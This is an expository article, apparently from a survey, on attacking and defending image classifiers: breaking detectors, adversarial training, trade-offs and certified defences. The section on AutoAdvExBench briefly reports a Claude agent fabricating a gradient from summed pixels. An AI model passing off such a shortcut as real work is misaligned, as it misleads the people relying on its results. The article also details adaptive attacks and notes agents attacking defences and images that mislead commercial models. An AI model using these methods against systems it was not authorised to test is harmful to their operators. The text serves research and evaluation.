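A classifier that cannot label an attacked image correctly might still detect the attack and refuse to label the image. Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. Six did much worse than their developers had believed, even when the attacker did not know that a detector was there. One detector, attached to the inner layers of a CIFAR-10 network, caught 99% of simple attacks. Against a stronger attack it caught 81%, and it also rejected 28% of ordinary images. Another relied on the border pixels of MNIST digits, which are almost always exactly zero and which attacks tended to change slightly. CIFAR-10 images do not have this pattern, so the detector could not detect attacks on them.

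To beat a detector they knew about, Carlini and Wagner treated its alarm as one more class. If $Z(x)_i$ are the classifier's scores for $N$ classes and $D(x)$ is positive whenever the detector raises the alarm, the extra class gets the score

$$G(x)_{N+1} = (D(x)+1)\cdot \max_{i \le N} Z(x)_i.$$

As long as the highest ordinary score is positive, the extra class scores highest exactly when the detector flags the image. An ordinary attack on $G$, aimed at any of the other classes, therefore fools both the classifier and the detector. Against one detector that was itself a neural network, this attack succeeded every time on MNIST images, with changes barely larger than those needed to fool the classifier alone.

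The strongest of the ten detectors runs a network many times with random parts switched off and rejects the image if the answers vary too much. The extra-class method failed against this detector, which still caught 60% of the attacks. A tester who had stopped there would have reported a decent defence. Carlini and Wagner found that the detector's score had badly behaved gradients, so they left it out of the attack and looked for an image that fooled many fixed versions of the network at once. This attack worked 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 it needed changes about five times as large, but they were still invisible. Carlini and Wagner concluded that no known property separates adversarial examples from ordinary images in general.

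There is also a mathematical reason to be wary of very good detectors. Florian Tramèr proved, in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, that a robust detector yields a robust classifier for half the budget. Suppose that a model with a detector labels an image $x$ correctly, and that for every altered version within ε it either gives the right label or rejects the input. Now build a classifier that never rejects:

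1. Take an input $\hat{x}$ that lies within ε/2 of $x$.
2. Search all images within ε/2 of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts. There is always at least one, because $x$ itself is in range.
3. Return the label of the image found. It is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε away from $x$, and the detector accepted it, so its label is right.

The converse also holds. Suppose a classifier is robust within ε/2, and an input is rejected if the classifier labels any image within ε/2 of it differently. If an attacker changes an image $x$ by up to ε, the midpoint between the original and the altered image is within ε/2 of both. The classifier labels the midpoint correctly because it is within ε/2 of the original, so the altered image either gets that same label or is rejected.

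Anyone who reports 90% robust detection at 8/255 is therefore also claiming that a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255 exists. If such a classifier would be far more robust than any known one, the test is probably flawed. But the search in step 2 is too slow to run in practice, because even half the budget allows far too many versions of an image to check. The theorem does not show that a fast robust detector requires a fast robust classifier, so it does not rule out detection as a practical defence.

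### How to test a defence properly

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a defence may be masking gradients:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than attacks with many steps.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box attacks.
- An attack with an unlimited budget does not always succeed.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none.
- A larger budget does not lead to more successful attacks.

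In each case the attack fails where it should do at least as well as a weaker one, or where success should be easy. These signs can reveal a bad test, but their absence does not show that a test is good. Many researchers nevertheless came to treat it as proof that gradients were sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list does not cover every case of masking, so a defence can pass all five checks and still score well because its gradients are masked.

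A good test has a stated threat model and attacks the whole defence, including any cleaning step. Its loss should rise only when the attacker gets closer to success, and the attack should run until more steps no longer help. Capping the attacker's computing time proves little, because a model is no more robust if an adversarial example takes ten seconds to find instead of one.

Testers also need to combine the results of their attacks image by image. If one attack fools the model on half of the test images and another fools it on the other half, accuracy is 50% under each attack alone, but the robust accuracy is zero. For detectors, Carlini and Wagner ask testers to report the share of attacks caught when 1% of ordinary images trigger a false alarm. They also warn against testing on MNIST alone, because several defences that helped a little on MNIST did nothing on CIFAR-10.

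Tramèr and colleagues add that for any attack, someone can build a defence that stops it but is still not robust. Testing against existing attacks is therefore a basic check, and most of the effort should go into designing an attack for the new defence. Publishing the code lets other people attack the defence too. Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors in the 2017 study because they came without code.

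### Can AI agents do the breaking?

Breaking a defence takes expert time and judgement that Tramèr and colleagues thought nobody could automate. *AutoAdvExBench* measures how well agents based on language models can do this work. Carlini, Rando and colleagues collected 51 implementations of published defences, along with 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to write a program that turns the images into adversarial examples. It succeeds if the defence's robust accuracy falls below half of its clean accuracy.

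In the first version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, broke 11 of the 51 published defences and 13 of the 24 exercises. It got 31 of the published defences to run in the required form and obtained some kind of gradient from 22. In one case it made up a gradient, using the sum of the input pixels. None of the models tested could break any of the 16 defences written in an old version of TensorFlow, mostly because the models kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. Much of the difficulty therefore came from old and messy software.

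The later conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports that Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the published defences, while the best combination of agents broke 37% of them and 87% of the exercises. Those models date from 2025, and current ones would very probably do better. The results are still weaker evidence than a careful re-evaluation by hand. Carlini and colleagues may have run some defences in simplified form or with poor settings, and a few of the published attacks on these defences were probably in the models' training data.

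*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that skilled people still routinely outperformed automated methods at attacking language models, but *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents have since devised attack algorithms that beat more than thirty earlier ones. *Claudini* proposes that defences should, at a minimum, be tested against this kind of automated research. That seems sensible as a minimum, since a defence that one agent fails to break may still be broken by another attacker.

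### How far the record supports pessimism

Each broken defence shows that one particular model is less robust than its developers said. Together, the breaks show that the field tested its work badly, and they make it reasonable to doubt any new defence that outsiders have not seriously attacked. They are also some evidence that no defence can work, but weaker evidence than the same number of independent failures would be, because seven of the nine defences from 2018 shared the same flaw.

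Athalye and colleagues took every eligible paper from one conference, and Tramèr and colleagues chose theirs for variety and reported the results for all of them, so the breaks can't be explained by a choice of easy targets. The vulnerability has also persisted. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered images with techniques around a decade old and misled current commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

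Adversarial training has held up better. The original CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues still has 44.04% accuracy under attack on RobustBench, not far below the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured in 2018. Years of better attacks have lowered the figure by a few points but have not shown the robustness to be illusory. Tramèr and colleagues also say that the ideas behind the defences they broke may have some merit. In one case, a network trained on partly masked and reconstructed pictures kept some robustness even without the rest of its defence. Partial robustness is therefore clearly possible. Only a proof could settle whether complete robustness is impossible, because the question covers every classifier that anyone could build, including ones nobody has tried.

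## How much robustness does adversarial training buy, and at what price?

Adversarial training, unlike gradient masking, removes some of a network's errors. On CIFAR-10 it has raised measured robust accuracy from 0% to about 74%. It needs far more computation and many more training images, and it lowers clean accuracy. Researchers disagree about whether the drop in clean accuracy is avoidable.

### Training against the worst case

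Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that make a network's average loss on the training images as small as possible. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss that an attacker could cause within the budget:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately, and the outer minimum is the trainer's. With a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, one training step goes as follows:

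1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Move each image to a random point within the budget around it.
3. Run seven rounds of PGD with steps of 2/255, leaving the network's parameters alone.
4. Compute the loss on the attacked images, using the original labels, and adjust the parameters in the direction that lowers it.
5. Discard the attacked images. The network has now changed, so the same pictures will need a new attack next time.

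Step 4 treats the attacked image as fixed, although changing the network also changes which perturbation is worst. For smooth functions, Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut by showing that the gradient at the worst perturbation also gives a direction that lowers the maximum loss. Real networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maxima, so the theorem does not strictly apply, but in the experiments the loss on attacked images still fell steadily.

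Adversarial training needs a strong attack and a large network. Networks trained at this budget with a one-step attack learned to handle the narrow set of images that the attack produces, but PGD still fooled them. Small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label, even though they could classify well after ordinary training.

The attack also makes training slow. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured the computation in forward passes (one run of the network on an image). An ordinary training step takes about 3. A step of their adversarial training takes about 27, or nine times as many: 21 for a ten-round attack, 2 for a loss that compares the network's outputs on the clean and attacked images, and 4 for computing the update.

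### Six years of the leaderboard

RobustBench gives these figures for CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Model | Images beyond the CIFAR-10 training set | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2018 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best model of 2020 | Outside data | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| A leading model of 2023 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
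| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Robust accuracy rose by almost 22 points between 2018 and late 2020, but by only 8 in the following four years. The 2024 model still led in April 2026, and *VanillaBench*, from July 2026, found no CIFAR-10 entry newer than 2024. Progress on this benchmark has clearly slowed, although someone may have trained a better model without submitting it. The accuracy figures are upper bounds measured with attacks, not proven guarantees, so a stronger attack could lower them. Robustness to small L∞ changes also may not carry over to other kinds of change.

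A good part of the gain came from extra training data. The 2020 model reached 65.87% robust accuracy when trained with outside images, while the same network design reached 57.14% without them. Later teams mostly used images produced by generative models.

Robust accuracy is much lower on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten, the leading model on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 42.66%. On ImageNet, the usual budget is 4/255, half that of CIFAR-100, and the 30 ImageNet models that *VanillaBench* counted have an average robust accuracy of 46.69%. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reports 47.60% for its best ImageNet model.

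### A predicted ceiling near 90%

To find out whether more computing would close the gap, Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight networks, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss on attacked test images from the size of the network and the amount of data. For synthetic images as good as real ones, it is

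$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. $E$ is what remains with an infinitely large network and unlimited data. The fitted value of $E$ corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%.

Even getting close to that ceiling would be impractical. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that it would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. Training their best model took a little over $10^{21}$ operations, roughly a billionth as many.

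The law was useful at the scale where the researchers could test it. It indicated that the 2023 model in the table, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of computing used to train it. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same amount of computing, scored 71.59%, almost a percentage point higher than the 2023 model.

The ceiling is much less certain. The formula includes a constant floor on the loss, so fitting it to data will usually produce one. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a simple power law without a floor to results from one synthetic dataset. It predicts a loss of 0.50 at $10^{25}$ operations, whereas the two formulas with a floor predict that the loss on that dataset cannot fall below about 0.55, however much computing is used. Every run used less than a thousandth of $10^{25}$ operations, so the experiments don't show which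 prediction is right. The law also describes only one family of networks and one training method, and a better method could have a different ceiling.

### When the horse is no longer a horse

Bartoldson and colleagues examined the attacked images for a cause of the ceiling. The definition of robust accuracy assumes that no permitted perturbation changes what an image shows. The team tested this assumption on the 2,629 of 10,000 test images for which AutoAttack had fooled their best model. Three team members and GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that can also process images, labelled each attacked image and rated their confidence as high or low.

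They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four testers gave the original label, or if one human tester did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images, or 28% of the model's remaining errors, were invalid. Many had become too ambiguous to recognise, but in 39% of the invalid images the attack had produced what looked like an object of a different class, and most human testers made the same mistake as the network.

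This happens because the model is fairly robust. An attack can fool an ordinary network with a pattern that means nothing to people, but to fool a robust network it often has to change features that people use too. Better defences may therefore give attackers a way to make images that deceive humans.

Leaving out the images that AutoAttack could make invalid raises the model's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. The other 1,902 errors are still real failures, so this flaw in the benchmark explains only a minority of the model's errors.

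The human testers' average accuracy over all 10,000 images was 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling, though the agreement could easily be a coincidence. The human figure assumes that people would correctly label all 7,371 images that the model got right, which nobody checked. It also doesn't measure human robustness, because the attacks targeted a network, not the testers. A network can in principle score higher than people on this benchmark, because the original label counts as correct even when the picture no longer matches it.

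### Is there a conflict between robustness and accuracy?

In *VanillaBench*'s comparison, the CIFAR-10 model with the highest accuracy on ordinary images is undefended and scores 99.50%. The most robust model scores 93.68%, so it makes almost thirteen times as many errors on those images. Part of that difference comes from network design. *VanillaBench* compared robust models with ordinary models of the same design and found that the robust ones were less accurate on ordinary images by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. This loss matters a great deal for most applications because ordinary inputs vastly outnumber attacks.

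Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argued that some loss may be inevitable. They constructed an artificial dataset in which each input has a label $y$ of +1 or −1 and two kinds of feature:

- One strong feature, which equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite 5% of the time.
- $d$ weak features, each a random number with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1.

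With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, a single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can move that mean to $-0.03y$, and the sign of the average is then right only 0.13% of the time. The same shift is too small to flip the strong feature, which is either +1 or −1, so a classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

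Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can escape this choice. With a clean accuracy of $1-\delta$, robust accuracy is at most

$$\frac{0.95}{0.05}\,\delta = 19\,\delta.$$

At 96% clean accuracy, robust accuracy can be at most 76%, and at 99% it can be at most 19%. An attacked +1 example with a correct strong feature looks exactly like an unaltered −1 example with a wrong one, so the classifier must give both the same answer and gets one of them wrong. A correct strong feature is 19 times as common as a wrong one, so each point of clean accuracy above 95% lowers the limit on robust accuracy by 19 points. More training data would not help, because the conflict is in the distribution itself.

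*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attack in this argument does not produce proper adversarial examples. The objection has some merit, because the attack in effect changes which answer is right, as the invalid images do for people. In the example with 10,000 features, someone who knew the distribution and saw a typical attacked input from class +1, with a correct strong feature, would calculate odds of more than three million to one in favour of −1. The objection matters less for photographs, because human judgement settles the correct label and people ignore most non-robust features.

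### Classes that lie far apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real image classes are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. They measured the L∞ distance between every CIFAR-10 training image and the nearest training image of another class. The smallest distance was 0.212, or 54 of the 255 steps. An attacker may move an image by up to 8 steps, so even if two images were moved towards each other, they would remain at least 38 steps apart. The researchers found similar results in three other datasets after setting aside a few duplicated or very noisy images.

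Yang and colleagues proved that a perfect classifier exists when classes are separated in this way. Suppose that any two images of different classes are at least $2r$ apart, and that the classifier gives each input the label of the class with the nearest member. If an attacker moves an image by less than $r$, the image is still less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other, so its label stays correct. The toy distribution does not meet this condition, because its random features are unbounded and can take the same values in both classes.

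However, the proof needs the complete set of possible images in each class, and a training set contains only a tiny sample. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured a dataset and not the underlying distribution. This limitation is more serious than they suggest, because samples from the toy distribution would pass the same test even though its trade-off is provably unavoidable. Among 60,000 points drawn from it with 10,000 weak features each, the nearest points with opposite labels would almost certainly be more than 4 apart, against a budget of 0.06. Wide gaps between the images in a dataset therefore don't rule out a trade-off.

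Yang and colleagues' findings about current training methods are more persuasive. Under ten rounds of PGD, their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of about 93% on its training images and 44% on test images. The network had enough capacity to fit the training images robustly, but its robustness did not carry over well to new ones. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, raised the robust accuracy of a related method from 48.58% to 52.32% without reducing clean accuracy. Dropout did not help plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

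Training for longer can reduce robustness on new images. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a network whose robust accuracy on test images jumped when the parameter updates were made smaller after 100 passes through the data, then fell as training continued. Researchers call this robust overfitting, and it helps explain why fresh images are so useful. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) recounts a theoretical result that also supports the need for more data. For data drawn from a mixture of Gaussian distributions, robust learning can require more examples than ordinary learning by a factor that grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of input values. For CIFAR-10, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55, although the actual factor depends on constants that the theory doesn't specify.

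The leaderboard results also suggest that much of the lost accuracy can be recovered. The outside images that improved the 2020 model's robustness also raised its clean accuracy, from 85.29% to 91.10%. On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS, which combines a robust network with an ordinary one, has a clean accuracy of 83.08% and a robust accuracy of 41.80%, compared with 75.22% and 42.66% for the leading model. Outside training data probably accounts for part of the gain of almost 8 points in clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues themselves found that adversarial training can improve clean accuracy when training images are scarce, and reduces it only when there are more.

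The conflict is real for current methods, though it has shrunk as data and methods have improved. It is still unclear whether it would disappear entirely, because neither the toy distribution nor the distances between images can show what an ideal classifier would do on real photographs.

### Smooth fits need more parameters

*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* restates a theorem by Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke about network size. The theorem measures smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which a function's output can change as its input changes. A small constant helps robustness because a small perturbation can then change the output only slightly.

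Suppose that there are $n$ training examples with $d$ input values each, that the labels contain some random noise, and that the model has $p$ parameters. If the model fits the training labels more closely than the noise would allow a perfect predictor to do, then with high probability

$$\text{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. About $n$ parameters are generally enough to fit $n$ labels, but with so few the Lipschitz constant must be at least around $\sqrt{d}$. Keeping it near 1 takes about $nd$ parameters, which is $d$ times as many. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so the two figures are 50,000 and roughly 154 million.

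The theorem relies on a property called isoperimetry, which many high-dimensional distributions have. Under isoperimetry, a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ takes nearly the same value at almost every random input, typically within about $L/\sqrt{d}$ of its average. To fit noisy labels, the function must differ noticeably from that average at many of the $n$ points. The chance that any given function does this is roughly $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent about $e^{p}$ meaningfully different functions, again ignoring logarithmic factors. For at least one of them to fit, $p$ has to be about as large as $nd/L^2$, and solving for $L$ gives the bound.

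*Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends the result to other settings, including functions with several outputs (such as a classifier's scores) and examples that are not independent.

The law fits the observation that small networks fail at adversarial training, and 154 million parameters is close to the size of the networks near the top of the leaderboard. That closeness doesn't mean much, because the formula omits constants. Photographs also vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways, which could greatly reduce the number of parameters required. And the bound doesn't apply to models that don't fit the noise in their labels.

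Reaching the law's minimum size does not make a network robust. The 79-million-parameter network beat one more than three times its size because it was trained on more images, so at this scale data seems to limit robustness more than the number of parameters.

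## What does a certified defence guarantee, and what does it leave out?

Testing a model with attacks gives only an upper limit on its robust accuracy. A certified defence gives a lower limit, called certified accuracy, which is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and whose predicted label provably stays the same under every change within the budget.

### Voting under noise

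Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into one with certificates by making it vote on noisy copies of the input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out how large a change such a vote can withstand. For one image, the procedure is:

1. Make many copies of the image and add fresh Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value.
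2. Run an ordinary classifier, the base classifier, on each copy and count the labels.
3. Return the label with the most votes.
4. From the counts, compute a lower bound $p_A$ on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and an upper bound $p_B$ on the probability of any other label.
5. Convert these two numbers into a radius. No perturbation with an L2 size below it can change the winner:

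$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the area under the curve to its left. It is 0 for $p = 0.5$, about 2.33 for 0.99 and about −2.33 for 0.01. With σ = 0.5, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, the radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

The formula is easiest to derive with two classes. Suppose that the base classifier labels 99% of the noisy copies "cat", and that nothing else is certain about it. An attacker who shifts the image by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. The proof looks for the classifier that would lose the most "cat" votes in this shift while still giving 99% of them to the original. By an argument like the Neyman-Pearson lemma in statistics, this worst classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with the missing 1% lying entirely on the side towards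 which the attacker is moving. In that direction the noise is a simple bell curve, so the boundary has to be $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$, or 1.16, away from the original image. After the shift, the probability of a "cat" vote is

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big),$$

and "cat" keeps its majority until the centre of the cloud reaches the boundary. Any other classifier with the same vote does at least as well. The guarantee therefore needs no knowledge of what happens inside the network, which can be as large and complicated as its designers like. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone.

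Within a radius of 1.16, an attacker could change one colour value across its entire range. But an ImageNet picture has 150,528 values, and an attacker who changes them all equally can move each by only 0.003, about three quarters of a brightness level on the 0–255 scale. The noise used in the vote is far larger, with a standard deviation of about 128 levels.

### What the vote costs

Nobody can compute the vote shares of a neural network exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated them. They used 100 noisy copies of each picture to guess the winner and another 100,000 to bound its share, which left at most a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds on a single graphics card. A prediction without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the vote was too close to call for 12% of the pictures. With 10,000 copies, this fell to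 1%.

Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, we can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that $p_A$ is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. Certified accuracy therefore falls abruptly to zero beyond that radius. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) includes a comparison on MNIST digits in which a smoothing method with σ = 0.25 has a certified accuracy of 96.9% at a radius of 0.75 and zero at a radius of 1. The classifier may well be robust at a radius of 1, but we can't prove it from the samples.

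More noise raises the limit but makes the pictures harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results show the trade-off:

| L2 radius | Noise σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

Because the proof works for any base classifier, researchers have since added a denoiser. In *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks*, Delattre and Cao (2025) describe how a diffusion model (an image generator that works by removing noise) first cleans each noisy copy, and an off-the-shelf classifier then labels it. They say this method gives the best certified results on large datasets such as ImageNet but needs 10,000 to 100,000 samples per image. The off-the-shelf classifier in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), for instance, is 88.6% accurate on ordinary ImageNet pictures and needs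 no retraining. The method resembles the purification defences that attackers broke with BPDA, but its certificate comes from counting votes, so it holds whether or not an attacker can obtain a useful gradient.

### Tracking ranges through a network

Bound propagation gives certificates without sampling. The version that needs the least computation, interval bound propagation, starts with the range of values each input can take within the budget and computes a range for every number inside the network, layer by layer.

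Suppose a tiny network has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both equal to 0.5, and an attacker may change each by up to 0.1. Both then lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The first layer computes $a = x_1 + x_2$, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and $b = x_1$, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The network predicts "cat" if $a - 1.5b$ is positive. The lowest value these ranges allow is $0.8 - 1.5 \times 0.6 = -0.1$, so the method cannot certify "cat".

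In fact "cat" is safe. The sum $a$ is 0.8 only if $x_1$ is 0.4, and $b$ is 0.6 only if $x_1$ is 0.6, so the two can't happen together. The true minimum is 0.1. Interval bounds don't account for such connections, and the resulting slack tends to build up from layer to layer. The method never certifies an input wrongly, but it fails to certify many that are robust.

An exact answer requires more work. Most of these networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. If a unit's range includes both signs, an exact verifier may have to examine both cases, and 30 such units allow more than a billion combinations. Branch-and-bound verifiers split the units one at a time and abandon a branch once its bounds settle the question, which often saves a lot of time. However, *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that exact verification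 of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is always fast.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) states that verifiers fail to certify even adversarially trained networks in a reasonable time. Researchers therefore train networks specifically for verification. Certified training reduces an upper bound on the loss, computed from the ranges, instead of the loss on attacked images. Surprisingly, the loosest bounds have worked best, apparently because they change more smoothly during training.

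Certified defences greatly reduce accuracy on clean images. One certified model on RobustBench, a five-layer network from ICLR 2020, has a clean accuracy of 44.73% on CIFAR-10, less than half that of an ordinary network. Its provable robust accuracy at 8/255 is 32.24%. AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to 32.64%, so its robustness is unresolved on only 40 of the 10,000 test images.

Newer methods, which combine the upper bound with the loss from an attack, have made progress, but less than their developers claimed. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) gave the competing methods the same tuning budget and compared them across the whole range of trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy. In this comparison, the gains of recent years shrank, particularly for larger perturbations, and many older results proved to have suffered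 from poor tuning. De Palma improved certified networks by training them to imitate the internal features of adversarially trained ones, but writes that the gap between certified and measured robustness remains.

### Networks that cannot change quickly

Another approach is to design a network whose scores change slowly, which means giving it a small Lipschitz constant $L$. If the network's top score exceeds the runner-up by a margin $M$, then no perturbation with an L2 size below

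$$\frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

can change the label. The $\sqrt{2}$ is there because the most efficient way to close the gap is to lower one score and raise the other. With $L = 1$ and a margin of 0.6, the radius is 0.42. One ordinary run of the network is enough to compute it.

Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a bound on $L$. Twenty layers with a constant of 2 each would give a bound of over a million, which would make the certificates worthless. Designers therefore hold every layer to a constant of 1, usually with orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching it. They also train the network to produce large margins, because a small constant doesn't help if the scores are nearly equal.

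In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled this design up to two billion parameters. They compare it with earlier networks of this type, including BRONet from 2025:

| Network | Dataset | L2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 87.2% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| BRONet | ImageNet | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
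| LipNeXt | ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt | ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

All of these networks except the ImageNet versions of LipNeXt were trained with extra synthetic images. The increase in clean accuracy is impressive, and much larger than the increase in certified accuracy. At a radius of 1 on ImageNet, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is still well below the 37% of the smoothed classifier from 2019. But LipNeXt's certificate needs no sampling and has no built-in chance of error.

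### What a certificate leaves out

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure. Their main objection is that a certificate proves that a label is stable, not that it is correct. A classifier that labels every picture "cat" would get a certificate for every picture. An attacker can also alter a picture of a dog enough that it gets a certificate for the label "cat".

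This objection is right, but it applies only to some attackers. Suppose a picture arrives with a certified radius of 1, and nobody could have moved it by more than 1. The original picture then lies within the radius and gets the same label, so the attack has not changed the model's answer. If a certified label is wrong, either the model was already wrong about the original or the attacker moved the picture by more than the radius.

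Attackers can easily go beyond the certified radius. Cullen and colleagues point out that many certified radii are too small to cover even invisible changes, and that a small rotation can be a large change in any of the usual norms. A guarantee in one norm also gives weak protection in another. On an image with $d$ values, an L2 radius of $r$ covers L∞ changes only up to $r/\sqrt{d}$. LipNeXt's L2 radius of 108/255 on CIFAR-10 covers an L∞ budget of just under 2/255. Covering the standard 8/255 would require an L2 radius about four times as large.

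Certified defences also leave many inputs without a certificate. Out of 100 ImageNet pictures, LipNeXt at a radius of 1 classifies about 22 correctly with a proof and 19 correctly without one, and gets 59 wrong even when nobody attacks it. A system that accepted only certified answers would have to turn away many ordinary users. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in smoothed classifiers. An attacker can stay inside the certified radius and still bring the vote so close to a tie that the classifier often gives no answer, which is a successful attack wherever the lack of an answer does damage.

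The proofs also assume exact mathematics, which software only approximates. LipNeXt's training method approximates a matrix function, so its matrices drift slightly from orthogonality, and its developers correct them after every pass through the data. The remaining rounding error is probably tiny, but the theorem assumes there is none. Cullen and colleagues warn that in differential privacy, another field that offers mathematical guarantees, researchers found attacks that exploited floating-point arithmetic. They describe certification code as far from ready for serious use and recommend open code that outsiders can check. They also recommend hiding certificates from untrusted users, because an attacker who knows the certified radius can skip searching inside it.

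### Guarantees that do not expire

The case for certification rests on the history of broken defences. Cohen and colleagues describe certification as an attempt to escape the "cat-and-mouse game" between attackers and defenders. If the proof and the code are sound, no attack will lower the 2020 certified network's figure of 32.24%. Better mathematics can only raise such a figure. For example, two earlier teams had proved radii for smoothing with Gaussian noise, and Cohen and colleagues' theorem proved larger ones for the same classifier.

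Cullen and colleagues accept that certificates hold against every attack within the budget. They also agree, up to a point, that partial protection is better than none. But they worry that the word "guarantee" will lead people to neglect other safeguards, such as screening rules and human checks. This is more an objection to how people advertise certificates than to the certificates themselves, and stating the norm and the radius would answer much of it. The small radii are a more serious problem, because clearer wording would not fix them.

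### Counting edits to a text

Certificates for text cover changes up to a set number of edits, instead of changes up to a set size. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) uses one such certificate for text classifiers, taken from earlier work by Huang and colleagues. It measures changes by edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. The classifier's output is decided by a vote over its predictions on randomly altered versions of the text, as a smoothed image classifier's is over noisy copies of an image.

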